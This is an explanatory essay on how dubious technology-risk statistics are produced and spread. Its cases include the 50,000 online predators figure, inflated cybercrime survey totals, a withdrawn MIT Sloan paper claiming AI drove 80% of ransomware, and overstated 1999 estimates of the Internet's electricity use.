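# How Dubious Statistics Spread in Debates About Technology Risk

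## What a risk statistic contains and how it can go wrong

A risk statistic is a number that describes how often a harm happens, how bad it is, or how likely someone thinks it is. Regulators, companies, journalists and campaigners use such numbers to argue about cars, vaccines, the Internet and artificial intelligence, and the same few figures tend to recur when the technology is new. Some of these figures are dubious, meaning that the evidence behind them does not support the claims people make with them. One example from the early Web is the 83.5% figure in a 1995 study of "cyberporn", which described one part of the network but which readers applied to the whole. Another is the 1999 claims that the Internet was using a large share of American electricity. The tools for checking such figures come mostly from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, and from sociologists who study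 how social problems win attention.

### The parts of a rate

Most risk statistics are fractions. The numerator is the number of cases counted, and the denominator is the total it is divided by. *Measures of Risk*, a chapter of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) epidemiology textbook, defines a rate as the frequency of an event in a defined population over a specified period.

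In an invented city of 200,000 people, a company runs 400 delivery robots on the pavements. In one year the robots drive 2 million miles, and the city's hospitals treat 20 people hit by them. A careful writer would report 10 hospital-treated injuries per million miles in that city in that year, and would add that the injuries come from hospital records and the miles from the company's log. This statistic has a numerator, a definition of a case, a denominator, a unit, a place, a period, a method and two sources, and changing any of them changes what it means.

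| What the writer changes | Calculation | Resulting claim |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator: residents | 20 ÷ 200,000 | One resident in 10,000 hurt in a year |
| Denominator: robots | 20 ÷ 400 | Five injuries a year for every 100 robots |
| Definition: overnight hospital stays only | 2 ÷ 2 million miles | One injury per million miles |
| Definition: every reported bump | 200 ÷ 2 million miles | 100 incidents per million miles |
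| Period: the first three months (15 injuries), times four | 15 × 4 | 60 injuries a year |
| Place: 300 cities of the same size | 20 × 300 | 6,000 injuries a year nationwide |
| Method: a survey in which 5 of 1,000 residents report an injury | 0.5% × 200,000 | 1,000 people hurt |

The first four claims are all true. The last three depend on assumptions that a reader of the claim never sees: that the bad first quarter was typical, that the other 300 cities have as many robots, that the five people in the survey remembered correctly and answered seriously. Five careless answers would be enough to multiply the hospital count by fifty. (The survey might also pick up real injuries that no hospital saw, which is why it isn't simply the worse method.)

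Now suppose that in the previous year the robots drove only 500,000 miles and injured 10 people. Injuries have doubled, but injuries per million miles have halved, from 20 to 10. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second accounts for exposure, the amount of use during which harm could occur. A resident wondering whether the pavement has become more dangerous needs the change in total injuries, while a council deciding whether this year's robots are better than last year's needs the change in injuries per mile.

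The same thing happens with real data. The CDC chapter uses an American health study that enrolled 189 diabetic men, of whom 100 (53%) had died by the follow-up about a decade later. The study recorded 911 deaths among all its men, so diabetics made up 11% of the deaths. Both percentages have the same 100 men as the numerator, but the reference class, the group that the rate describes, is diabetic men for the 53% and men who died for the 11%. A writer who had only the 11% might think diabetes mattered little, although the diabetic men died at about twice the rate of the others (26%).

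The denominator should also contain only people who could become cases, so a rate of ovarian cancer leaves out men. And it should reflect how long researchers observed them. In another of the CDC's examples, researchers followed 2,100 women for up to four years and found 16 new diagnoses of heart disease, but they lost touch with most of the women. Dividing 16 by 2,100 and then by four gives 1.9 cases per 1,000 women a year, but this assumes that every woman who dropped out stayed healthy. Dividing 16 by the total time the researchers observed the women, 6,400 years, gives 2.5.

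### Five faults

A figure can be fabricated, inflated, misquoted, mismatched or outdated. These faults overlap, but each calls for a different check.

A fabricated figure is not based on any count. In *More Damned Lies and Statistics*, the sociologist Joel Best (2004) gives the example of the claim that falling coconuts kill 150 people each year. Nobody keeps track of coconut deaths, and the medical literature that Best cites contains a few injuries and no deaths. Journalists liked the number because it made other dangers look reassuringly small by comparison.

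An inflated figure exaggerates a real problem. In the early 1980s, American activists claimed that nearly two million children went missing each year and that strangers kidnapped 50,000 of them. Journalists and social scientists later showed that these estimates were unreasonably high. Part of the trouble was how to define a missing child. Best asks how old a child can be, how long an absence must last, and whether a child staying with the wrong parent at a known address is missing at all. A narrow definition can just as easily make a problem look smaller. Critics of the official US unemployment rate complained that it left out people who had given up looking for work and part-timers who wanted full-time jobs. When Best was writing, these two groups together outnumbered the officially unemployed.

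Misquotation happens when someone repeats a real number but attaches it to something else. *Beware of Statistics* (Dini, 2003) retells Best's account of an estimate that 150,000 American women had anorexia. Other writers turned this into 150,000 deaths from anorexia, although records attribute only about 70 deaths a year to it. Checking any mortality table would have revealed the error. In 2003, according to the CDC, all causes together killed 128,924 Americans aged 25 to 44.

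In a mismatched figure, the numerator and the denominator describe different things. *Loose numbers*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes another of Best's cases, an estimate that perhaps 6% of priests in treatment had at some point felt attracted to young people. It became the claim that 6% of all priests had had sex with children. This version replaced attraction with sexual acts in the numerator and priests in treatment with all priests in the denominator. The robot company could instead understate its local injury rate by dividing the city's 20 injuries by the 40 million miles that its machines have driven worldwide since its founding. The result, 0.5 injuries per million miles, is a twentieth of the true local rate.

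Outdated figures were correct when they were first produced. The robots' rate of 20 injuries per million miles was correct for the first year but is double the correct rate for the second. A figure can also become outdated because the counting rules change. Dini reports that American deaths from Alzheimer's disease were expected to jump by at least 55% between the 1998 and 1999 statistics because officials had adopted a new classification of causes of death. Anyone who compared the two figures without knowing this would wrongly conclude that deaths had surged.

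### Best's account, and the worst social statistic ever

Checklists of faults leave out the people involved, and Best's main contribution was to include them. *Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics* (Best, 2001) argues that every statistic results from someone's choices about definitions, measurements and samples, and that the people who publicize it want something. Activists want concern, charities want donations, companies want sales, and reporters want a story. These motives do not make them liars. *Lies, Calculations and Constructions* (Best, 2005) stresses that sincere advocates who are bad with numbers spread many of the bad statistics.

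Best writes that some statistics are bad from the start because they are guesses or come from dubious data. Others become bad when their meaning or size changes as people repeat them, and he coined the term "mutant statistic" for these. His main example is a sentence from a graduate student's dissertation prospectus, which read, "Every year since 1950, the number of American children gunned down has doubled." Best assumed that the student had copied it wrongly, but when he went to the library, he found the identical sentence in a 1995 volume of an academic journal.

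The claim can't be right even if the number in 1950 was one child, the smallest it could be. Doubling every year would make it 1,024 children in 1960 and 32,768 in 1965, a year in which the FBI identified 9,960 criminal homicides in the whole country, adults included. The annual number would pass one million in 1970 and one billion in 1980. In 1987 it would reach 137 billion, more than the estimated 110 billion human beings who have ever lived. By 1995, when the article appeared, it would be just over 35 trillion.

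Best wrote to the article's author, who had taken the figure from a 1994 yearbook of the Children's Defense Fund, an advocacy group. The yearbook's sentence read, "The number of American children killed each year by guns has doubled since 1950." One doubling over 44 years is growth of about 1.6% a year. By moving a few words, the author had changed the claim to a doubling every year, which is growth of 100% a year. A journal editor then accepted the sentence, and a student copied it with a careful footnote.

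The original claim also needs some care. Best notes that the US population grew by about 73% over the same period, so a doubling of deaths would be a rise of roughly 16% per head. This calculation uses the whole population, and the number of children may have grown faster or slower. The yearbook's sentence also leaves unclear whether "children" included people in their early twenties, as some of the Fund's statistics on violence did, and whether the deaths included suicides and accidents.

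Best holds that a statistic can deserve belief even though all statistics are products of choices. Careful records from police, hospitals and coroners, for example, can give a fairly accurate count of children who have been shot. Every number has flaws, so the useful question is whether they are bad enough to make it unfit for its purpose. A source's stake in a number is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove it wrong. The doubling claim is unusually easy to catch because anyone with a calculator can refute it, whereas most mutant statistics are more plausible.

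### Measurements, estimates, forecasts and personal probabilities

People can copy a figure accurately and still misunderstand what kind of number it is. The figure of 20 hospital patients in the robot city is a measurement, because somebody counted them. The total number of people hurt, including those who treated their injuries at home, is an estimate that an analyst would have to infer from partial data. A figure for next year's injuries is a forecast that depends on assumptions about how many robots the company will add. An engineer who puts the chance of a robot killing someone within five years at 10% is stating a personal probability, which is a degree of belief.

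Official statisticians routinely distinguish some of these. The US Census Bureau uses "estimate" for past and present populations and "projection" for future ones based on assumptions about births, deaths and migration. When both exist for the same date, they may differ, and the Bureau normally advises using the estimate.

Personal probabilities differ from the other kinds of risk statistic. In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2024) compares two parts of a weather forecast. Anyone can check a predicted temperature with a thermometer, but there is no similar way to check a 70% chance of rain, because it either rains or it doesn't. He concludes that, outside a few special settings such as dice, lotteries and some physics and genetics, a probability is a judgement based on someone's knowledge and assumptions rather than an estimate of a "true" value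 in the world.

Another statistician, Andrew Gelman, objects in *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025) to singling out probability. He argues that Spiegelhalter's remarks about judgement and doubtful assumptions would apply to almost any area of mathematics. He has a point, and it applies even to counting. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) observe in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* that the meaning of "unemployed" depends on a changing convention, and that even "tiger" needs a clear definition before anyone can count tigers.

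So judgement enters all four kinds of number, but in practice they differ in how they can be shown to be wrong. A recount can correct a measurement, and better data can correct an estimate. A forecast can't be checked until its date arrives. A single outcome is very weak evidence about a personal probability, since a dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain. But a long run of such judgements can be tested, because rain should fall on about 70% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance. Statisticians call this agreement between stated confidence and results "calibration". Someone who gives one probability for one unprecedented event has no such record on that question.

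Governments have suffered from stating uncertainty vaguely or leaving it out. Spiegelhalter recounts that in 1961 American military chiefs gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, but the report that reached President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". The invasion failed. An official inquiry into the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons, summarised by van der Bles and colleagues, found no deliberate distortion. It did find that the public dossier left out the secret assessments' warnings about the limits of the intelligence, or stated them too weakly.

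Ordinary readers seem to sense some of the difference between predictions and current estimates. In experiments with figures for COVID-19 deaths, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), participants generally saw the predictions as more uncertain but trusted them no less. The predictions also had different magnitudes and wider ranges, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being a prediction.

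### Why new technologies invite bad figures

When a technology is new, there are very few events to count. Suppose the robots' 2 million miles in a year included no deaths. If the true rate were 1.5 deaths per million miles, we would expect three deaths over that distance, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. A year without deaths therefore cannot rule out rates almost that high. A single death that year would also be weak evidence for a rate of one per 2 million miles.

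The technology also changes while people are measuring it. The invented fleet quadrupled its mileage in a year and halved its injury rate, so a study that took two years to publish would describe machines very different from those on the street.

Outsiders sometimes can't calculate a rate because they don't have the records. Hospitals can count injuries, but only the company knows how many miles were travelled. Older subjects have the same problem. Best describes attempts to compile national data on whether American police shootings were justified, which failed partly because some departments would not share their records. He also suspects that one wrong figure lasted more than twenty years because no official agency collected the data. People repeated that the average American woman becomes a widow at 56, but demographers eventually calculated that the average was about 65 in 1970 and 69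 in 1988.

People who have or produce data on a new product usually have a stake in the result. The maker wants customers and permits, while opponents want restrictions. Either side can exploit missing data, a critic by offering a large guess and a company by reporting that it knows of no serious harm. Best saw this in arguments over vaccines, where supporters predictably called the harm virtually nonexistent and opponents insisted that it was widespread.

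Reassuring errors can also arise without a company promoting them. When fears of a wave of child kidnappings spread through the American press in 2002, some reporters countered that the crime was becoming rarer, since the FBI had investigated more kidnappings the year before. But the FBI investigates only a few of the country's kidnappings, so a drop in its caseload could not show whether the total had gone up or down.

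## How unsupported figures are produced

In November 2005 Chris Hansen (2005), a correspondent for the television programme *Dateline NBC*, wrote about would-be child abusers on the Internet. He said that, according to law enforcement officials, "50,000 predators are online at any given moment". People making claims about kidnapping in the 1980s had used the same number. Reporters who looked for the source of the online estimate could not find anyone who had made it.

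### A guess that nobody owned

In 2006 the US Attorney General, Alberto Gonzales, used the figure in a speech about a new campaign against Internet predators. Reason (2007) recounts how Jason McLure, a reporter at the newspaper Legal Times, traced it back. Gonzales had credited *Dateline*, which credited a retired FBI agent who consulted for the show. The agent wasn't sure where the number had come from.

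Hansen and the agent, Ken Lanning, gave a more awkward account on the radio programme *On the Media* (WNYC Studios transcript, *Prime Number*). Hansen said he already had the number when he went to Lanning. He told Lanning that it kept surfacing and asked whether it was reliable. Lanning answered that he had heard it too, and that under some definitions of a predator it could be a very low estimate. Hansen took this as confirmation. Lanning told the programme that he could neither confirm nor refute the number, though it had seemed fairly reasonable to him. Legal Times reported that spokespeople for the FBI and for two centres that deal with crimes against children knew of no research supporting the number.

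Lanning had noticed that 50,000 was also the figure given for children kidnapped each year, which research in the early 1990s cut to between 200 and 300. In the late 1980s, he had come across the same number for the people satanic cults supposedly sacrificed each year. That would have been more than twice the total number of murders in the country, which was 20,000 to 23,000 a year at the time. He called 50,000 a "Goldilocks number", neither too small to matter nor too large to believe.

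Even as a guess, the predator figure is incomplete. Hansen's sentence does not define a predator or name a country. It also gives only the number online "at any given moment", and we can't work out the total without knowing how long predators spend online. If they averaged one hour a day, 50,000 at any moment would mean 1.2 million predators, while an average of eight hours would mean 150,000.

When *On the Media* asked Hansen whether he would keep using the number, he said *Dateline* had used it in the first two stories of the series but not in the last three. He didn't think anyone had decided whether to change the early ones. *The Online Predator Scare*, published by the American media-criticism group FAIR, alleges that he "more or less concocted" the figure. The interviews support only the lesser charge that he broadcast a number he had not verified and mistook an expert's noncommittal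 answer for an endorsement. Lanning still thought there might well be 50,000 predators online, but he didn't know.

### Ten billion dollars from one answer

A figure from a survey has an identifiable source, but it can still be unreliable when the survey asks about money. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley examined how analysts estimate national losses from online crime. Suppose that 1,000 respondents represent 200 million adults. The analyst in effect multiplies every dollar of reported loss by 200,000, so one person who falsely reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

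In many surveys, small errors in both directions roughly cancel out, but errors in reported cybercrime losses don't, because a loss can't be less than zero. Someone who lost $500 can understate it by $500 at most but can overstate it by any amount. The "sex" in the paper's title refers to surveys of sexual partners, where researchers can see this effect. Men report between three and nine times as many female partners as women report male ones, although the averages must match in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. The gap almost disappears among the 90% of respondents who report fewer than 20 partners, and most of it comes from a few men who claim 100 or 200. Cybercrime surveys have the same weakness, but researchers have no second group whose answers they could compare to detect it.

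Florêncio and Herley found cases in which one or two survey answers could change a national estimate. In a 1983 Federal Reserve survey, one household's incorrectly recorded answer raised the estimate of American household wealth by $1 trillion, or 10%. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft and discarded two answers it judged invalid, including a claim of $999,999 for stolen intellectual property. Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion to a total of $15.6 billion.

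The FTC's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion. Straight Statistics' *Cybercrime claims* joked about the apparent dip in 2006. But the 2006 total would have been about $53 billion if the two rejected answers had been included, so the dip might reflect only how strictly someone checked the largest answers.

Rare crimes make matters worse, for three reasons:

- Few respondents have anything to report. A survey by the research firm Javelin reached 4,000 people, but by Florêncio and Herley's calculation only about three of them were victims of phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal passwords or money.
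- Victims may be keener to answer. If 1% of the population are victims, and half of them reply but only a tenth of everyone else does, victims will make up 4.8% of the respondents.
- Some people make things up. If 1% of the population are victims and another 1% are habitual liars, up to half of the reported cases could be inventions.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the existing surveys of cybercrime losses. Their case against the totals is convincing, but the true losses are not necessarily smaller, because a survey can underestimate them even when everyone answers honestly. In their model of American wealth, the richest 0.01% of households own about 11% of everything, and a survey of 1,000 households has only a one in ten chance of including any of them. If cybercrime losses are as concentrated, most small surveys will miss the worst cases. Florêncio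 and Herley recommend publishing the median loss beside the mean, since a large gap between the two shows how much the mean depends on a few answers.

Larger samples also reduce the effect of a single false answer. Breen, Herley and Redmiles (2022) surveyed 11,953 Americans for *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals*. If those respondents represented 200 million adults, one false claim of a $50,000 loss would still add about $840 million to the estimated total, compared with $10 billion in a survey of 1,000 people.

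The best-known total in this field is $1 trillion a year. Florêncio and Herley quote it from written testimony to a US Senate committee in March 2009, in which Edward Amoroso, AT&T's chief security officer, put cybercrime revenues at about that amount. Other claims from the same two years were as low as $560 million, about 1,800 times less.

Amoroso's figure was for what criminals earn, which differs from what crime costs. In the FTC's 2006 survey, the typical victim thought the thief had obtained $500 but personally lost nothing. The claim about costs came from the security company McAfee, which announced in January 2009 that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion in 2008. McAfee had projected this from a survey in which companies put their combined losses of intellectual property at $4.6 billion. The projection therefore multiplied the reported losses about two hundredfold.

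### A definition that settles the answer

In April 2025 the research group Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper about ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. The paper attributed 80.83% of 2,811 ransomware incidents to attackers who use AI. Two of its four authors worked at MIT Sloan, and the other two worked at Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk.

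The paper labelled eight criminal groups as AI-enabled and counted every attack by those groups in 2024, which came to 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks. It did not examine the individual attacks for signs of AI. If a member of a group had once used a chatbot to polish an email, this method would count all the group's attacks that year.

The total used to calculate the share is also odd. The paper calls it "total recorded ransomware events", but it equals the number of attacks in 2024 by just ten groups (the eight labelled ones plus Play and Medusa) and leaves out every other ransomware group. A table elsewhere in the paper lists all ten as "AI-associated" groups, and by that standard the share would have been 100%.

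The same table gives figures for 2023, so anyone can repeat the calculation for the year before.

| Attacks recorded by Siegel and colleagues | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight groups labelled AI-enabled | 2,262 | 2,272 |
| Play and Medusa | 489 | 539 |
| All ten groups | 2,751 | 2,811 |
| Share "attributed to AI" | 82.2% | 80.8% |

The table labels groups rather than attacks, so the paper's method would give a high percentage for AI's share of ransomware in any year when these groups were busy. The method also gives a slight fall in that share for 2024, but the table does not show that the share fell.

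The evidence for the labels is weak. The authors cite one web page for each group, without explaining what on the page shows that the group used AI. Four of the pages are advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Akira accounts for 314 attacks. The page cited for it has a title warning that the group was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the attacks counted took place in 2024. The page for FunkSec does describe the group as powered by AI, but counting only FunkSec's 74 attacks would have given a figure of 2.6%.

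The paper's wording also grew stronger, from incidents that "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" in the methods section to AI that "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in the executive summary. By September, the trade journalist Sivesind (2025) had written in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered the attacks.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". In comments quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), he objected that it offered no evidence for describing almost every major group as using AI, and that it called Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, AI-driven. According to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he also said that investigators responding to attacks mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched equipment.

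Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, complained that the authors counted a group if it used AI "for anything in any capacity" and never explained how they knew. He had tracked many of the groups and was sure they did not use AI. He added that several of the groups in the paper had died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed.

Hutchins's point about the missing method is decisive. His point about defunct groups damages the authors' credibility more than their count, because all eight groups counted have recorded attacks in 2024. His certainty that particular gangs did not use AI is also open to doubt, since an outsider can't see whether a criminal asked a chatbot for help with an email. The evidence in 2025 justified saying that the share was unknown.

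MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The school also removed references to the paper from an article by Church, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, according to an editor's note on the article. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, Safe Security was funding the collaboration and two MIT professors sat on a board at the company. The paper recommends automated, AI-driven risk assessment and cites a Safe Security blog post in support.

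Michael Siegel, the lead author, told reporters that he and his colleagues were working on a new version. He said the paper's main points were "that the use of AI in ransomware attacks is increasing", that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. The second and third points are reasonable, and neither depends on the 80.83% figure. The first may well be true, but the paper contains no measurement that could show it.

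Criminals use AI, and more of them have started since Beaumont said in 2025 that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", a remark that now looks outdated. In November 2026 the security company Bitdefender described an attack on British schools in which a language model seemed to be running some of the commands. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, distinguishes attacks in which AI writes the malware from those in which it helps human programmers and those in which it carries out the break-in. He classed the schools case as a hybrid of human and AI operation, the first that Bitdefender had investigated. But his team could not get into the attacker's machine, so it inferred the model's role from the timing and style of the commands.

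Percentages still appear without these distinctions. The headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, from October 2026, would fit any of Baciu's categories. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026), published in July, reported a survey by the security company Proofpoint in which 65% of security professionals at attacked organisations believed that AI had made the attack more effective. Most of them presumably had no more access to the attacker's machine than Bitdefender did. Well-written fake emails are a clue that AI was used, but people can write those too.

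### Gains without credible data

Claims about benefits fail in similar ways. In November 2024, an MIT doctoral student in economics posted a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper claimed that scientists in a large company's materials laboratory discovered 44% more materials when the company gave them an AI tool, which led to 39% more patent filings and a 17% rise in new product designs that used the materials. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's best-known economists, praised the work in the Wall Street Journal.

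Six months later, Acemoglu and Autor disowned the student's paper. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), they said they had developed concerns over time and taken them to the university, which began a confidential review in early February. They now had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT used the same words in a letter asking the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn, because the student had not done so when told to. MIT also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, to which the student had submitted the paper. The student had by then left MIT.

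MIT cited student privacy laws and did not publicly explain what was wrong with the data. It wrote of mitigating "the effects of misconduct" but never specified what the misconduct was. So the public record does not show whether the student invented the laboratory's results, altered them or obtained them in some other improper way.

The problem in the ransomware paper was easier to catch because the tables were public and a reader could find it by adding up a column. Readers of the materials preprint could check whether the statistics followed from the data, but they would have needed the company's records to check whether the data came from a real laboratory. Expertise was little help, and Acemoglu and Autor both praised the preprint early on.

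The withdrawal means that the 44% figure should not be used as evidence that AI helps materials scientists, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help them. Acemoglu and Autor went public because they worried that the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

### Who wants a number

Steve Ross, who taught a class on reporting numbers at Columbia University's journalism school, told *On the Media* that for decades editors had been telling reporters to add a number to a story because it "builds credibility". But for most crimes there was no good number to add. Ross noted that the main national crime statistics tracked only eight offences, which did not include child pornography. Carl Bialik, who wrote a column on dubious numbers for the Wall Street Journal, thought that reporters' strongest bias was probably towards their own stories, which makes a number that fits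 the story hard for them to reject.

Officials and campaigners have causes to promote, some of which attract little scrutiny. Bialik observed that child protection has no "natural critic", because anyone who argues that the problem is smaller than people think risks appearing to side with predators. He agreed with the campaigners' goal but thought they often used dubious numbers to advance it.

Security vendors sell protection against the dangers they measure. Proofpoint, for instance, sells email security, and its ransomware report advises organisations to stop attacks at the point of entry. Florêncio and Herley quote researchers who warned that both vendors and police may have reasons to over-report or under-report security failures. But vendors also hold much of the best data on attacks, so ignoring everything they publish would be a mistake.

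Academics compete for attention and funding, and a precise, surprising percentage helps with both. Insurers, by contrast, need accurate estimates, because they lose customers if they overestimate losses and pay out too much if they underestimate them. In 2010, when estimates of a trillion dollars in losses were already circulating, the head of cybersecurity at the insurer Chubb said her industry had "no expected loss data".

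A bad figure can be an invention or a careless mistake, and knowing the motive behind it doesn't settle which. If a survey respondent makes up a $50,000 loss and an analyst multiplies it by 200,000 without checking, the respondent has invented a figure and the analyst has been careless. Hansen was careless with the predator figure, whoever first came up with it. Siegel and his co-authors also seem careless rather than dishonest, because people trying to deceive readers would be unlikely to print the table that exposes the problem. MIT's language about the materials preprint suggests something worse than carelessness, without alleging invention.

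An honest rough estimate can be as wrong as any of these figures, but its author admits that it is rough and shows how to change it. The FTC's identity theft total for 2006 was shaky, though the agency disclosed that it had dropped two answers, why it had dropped them, and how many billions of dollars they would have added, so anyone who disagrees with that decision can put them back.

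## How repetition and citation change a figure

The FTC's note about its two rejected answers helps only people who read the FTC's own report. Most readers find a statistic in a later document, whose writer found it in an earlier one. These documents form a citation chain, which runs from the figure's origin to its latest user. Each writer in the chain decides how much of the original description to copy. Caveats take up space and weaken a sentence, so writers tend to drop them first. The next writer sees the number without its caveats and may apply it to something broader, or change "could cost" to "costs". Later someone credits the number to the best-known organisation that has repeated it, and it then looks like that organisation's finding.

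### From a conference paper to $50 billion

In 1989 Jane Clemmensen, who had been a research engineer at SRI International in the mid-1980s, gave a paper at an industry conference on power quality. Power quality is how closely an electricity supply keeps to its ideal voltage and waveform. Small dips and spikes can disrupt machinery even when the lights stay on. Clemmensen wanted to show that the problem was much bigger than the roughly $1.2 billion-a-year market for equipment to fix it.

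*Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002) reprints Clemmensen's calculation of what power quality problems cost American manufacturers. A quality expert had claimed that these manufacturers spent as much as 25 cents of every sales dollar on quality problems of all kinds. Clemmensen attributed 1.5 to 3 cents of this to power quality. Manufacturers' sales in 1987 were $853.6 billion, which gave a cost of $12.8 billion to $25.6 billion. She presented the 1.5 to 3 cents as a guess, writing "Let us estimate", and added that a true economic study would work out the cost for each industry separately. Her total covered only manufacturing and left out power cuts.

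Business Week printed the top of Clemmensen's range in 1991, and the Wall Street Journal printed the bottom in 1992. Neither gave the other end or told readers that the estimate was illustrative and covered only manufacturing. Two other analysts cited $25 billion as the cost to the whole economy of all reliability problems, including power cuts. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research group that American utilities support, based a figure of $50 billion for all reliability problems on her estimate. EPRI told Koomey and his co-authors that the $50 billion allowed for inflation. But US consumer prices rose by a little less than half between 1987 and 1999, which would raise $25.6 billion to only about $38 billion.

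In June 2000 Banc of America Securities cited the $50 billion figure in a report for investors. The bank got EPRI's name wrong and described the whole sum as losses from power-quality breakdowns in 1999. It added that the losses could pass $100 billion as more commerce moved to the web, but gave no calculation. A year later the Washington Post credited EPRI with an estimate of $15 billion to $30 billion in losses from "power interruptions". The range was close to Clemmensen's, but she had excluded power interruptions from hers.

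The true cost may have been as large as these claims or larger. In 2002 the New York Times quoted a newer EPRI estimate of $104 billion a year for power failures and another $15 billion for power quality. Koomey and colleagues, including Clemmensen (by then Jane Thornton), wrote that nobody really knew whether the $50 billion figure was too high.

They also counted how often journalists dropped the conditions from a public estimate. The US Geological Survey had estimated how much oil lay under part of the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska. Its estimates depended on the area, the oil price, whether extraction had to be profitable, and the level of confidence. Of 35 news stories, 24 gave a figure of 16 billion barrels, and only three mentioned probability. The Survey saw only a 5% chance of finding that much oil. The figure also covered a larger area than the one Congress was debating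 and left out the cost of extraction. For the disputed area alone, the average estimate of the oil worth extracting at $20 a barrel was 3.2 billion barrels.

### Eight per cent of America's electricity

Clemmensen's arithmetic was sound for its purpose and would have stayed harmless if copied carefully, but the figures that Peter Huber and Mark Mills published in Forbes in May 1999 were unsound from the start. They wrote that the Internet used 8% of US electricity, that all computers and office equipment used 13%, and that "half of the electric grid" would power the digital economy within a decade. The article summarised a report by Mills, *The Internet Begins with Coal*. According to RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, Mills had prepared the report for the Greening Earth Society, a group that the coal-centred Western Fuels Association funded.

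Mills had divided the Internet into eight categories of equipment and activity, from office computers to the manufacture of the machines. For most categories, he multiplied the number of devices by the power each drew and the hours it ran. In December 1999, Jonathan Koomey, an energy analyst at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and four co-workers checked his inputs at the Environmental Protection Agency's request. The results are in Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*.

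Mills assumed that a personal computer with its accessories drew 1,000 watts. The Berkeley group had measured about 40 watts for a recent computer, and a typical monitor drew 90, so they thought 200 watts was generous even with a share of a printer. For mainframes, Mills took an industry count of every computer costing more than $350,000 and assumed each used roughly as much power as a supercomputer. He took his number of web servers from an article that had counted websites, although one server can host dozens of sites.

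| Equipment (billion kWh a year) | Mills | Corrected by Koomey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of major Internet companies | 72 | 5.5 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 |
| These five together | 242 | 24.6 |

These five categories made up 82% of Mills's total. Mills also assumed that every router, a device that directs traffic on a network, drew 1,000 watts. In the 2002 paper, Koomey and colleagues cited measurements of 40 watts or less for the vast majority of routers. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey 2000) put most models from the main manufacturer at about 100 watts. Mills's figure was therefore too high by a factor of 10 to 25.

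The memo found that Mills had overestimated the Internet's electricity use about eightfold. Some of the corrections were guesses too. Nobody had data on how many sites a typical server hosted, so the group assumed five. Even if each server had hosted only one site, the corrected total in the table would rise only to 33 billion kWh, less than a seventh of Mills's figure.

Mills got the 13% by adding 5% to the 8%, because he had misunderstood an earlier article by Koomey. In June 2000 the Berkeley group finished a full inventory of American office, telecommunications and network equipment. The equipment accounted for about 3% of the country's electricity use, including the electricity used to make it, so the 13% was about four times too high. Consultants at Arthur D. Little later supported these findings.

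Mills defended himself before a House subcommittee in February 2000. His best argument relied on a 1995 study by the Berkeley laboratory, which had put commercial computing at about 50 billion kWh in 1993. He asked how office PCs could be using only 7 billion after years of explosive growth. Koomey answered that the 50 billion included printers, mainframes and minicomputers. PCs and monitors accounted for 17 billion. Mills had counted only 45% of office PCs as online, and only about a third of their working hours as Internet use. Applying those two fractions to the 17 billion gives 2.5 billion kWh.

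Mills also complained that his critics would not give their own figure for the Internet. He had asked whether he could quote them as believing it was 1%, which is 8% divided by eight. Koomey refused. He argued that nobody could say how much of a PC's electricity belonged to the Internet when its owner also used it for letters and accounts, and that stating 1% would imply more precision than his corrections had. He was wise to refuse, but a 1% figure still reached the press. An Associated Press story later reported that the equipment needed to power the Internet used "from 1 percent to as high as 13 percent" of national demand. Koomey and colleagues say that range combined figures that were not comparable.

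### How the number acquired better sources

The same 2002 paper lists six news stories, three editorials and reports from five investment banks that used the Forbes numbers with little or no sign that anyone disputed them. About twenty other stories mentioned the dispute, but most left the impression that experts simply disagreed.

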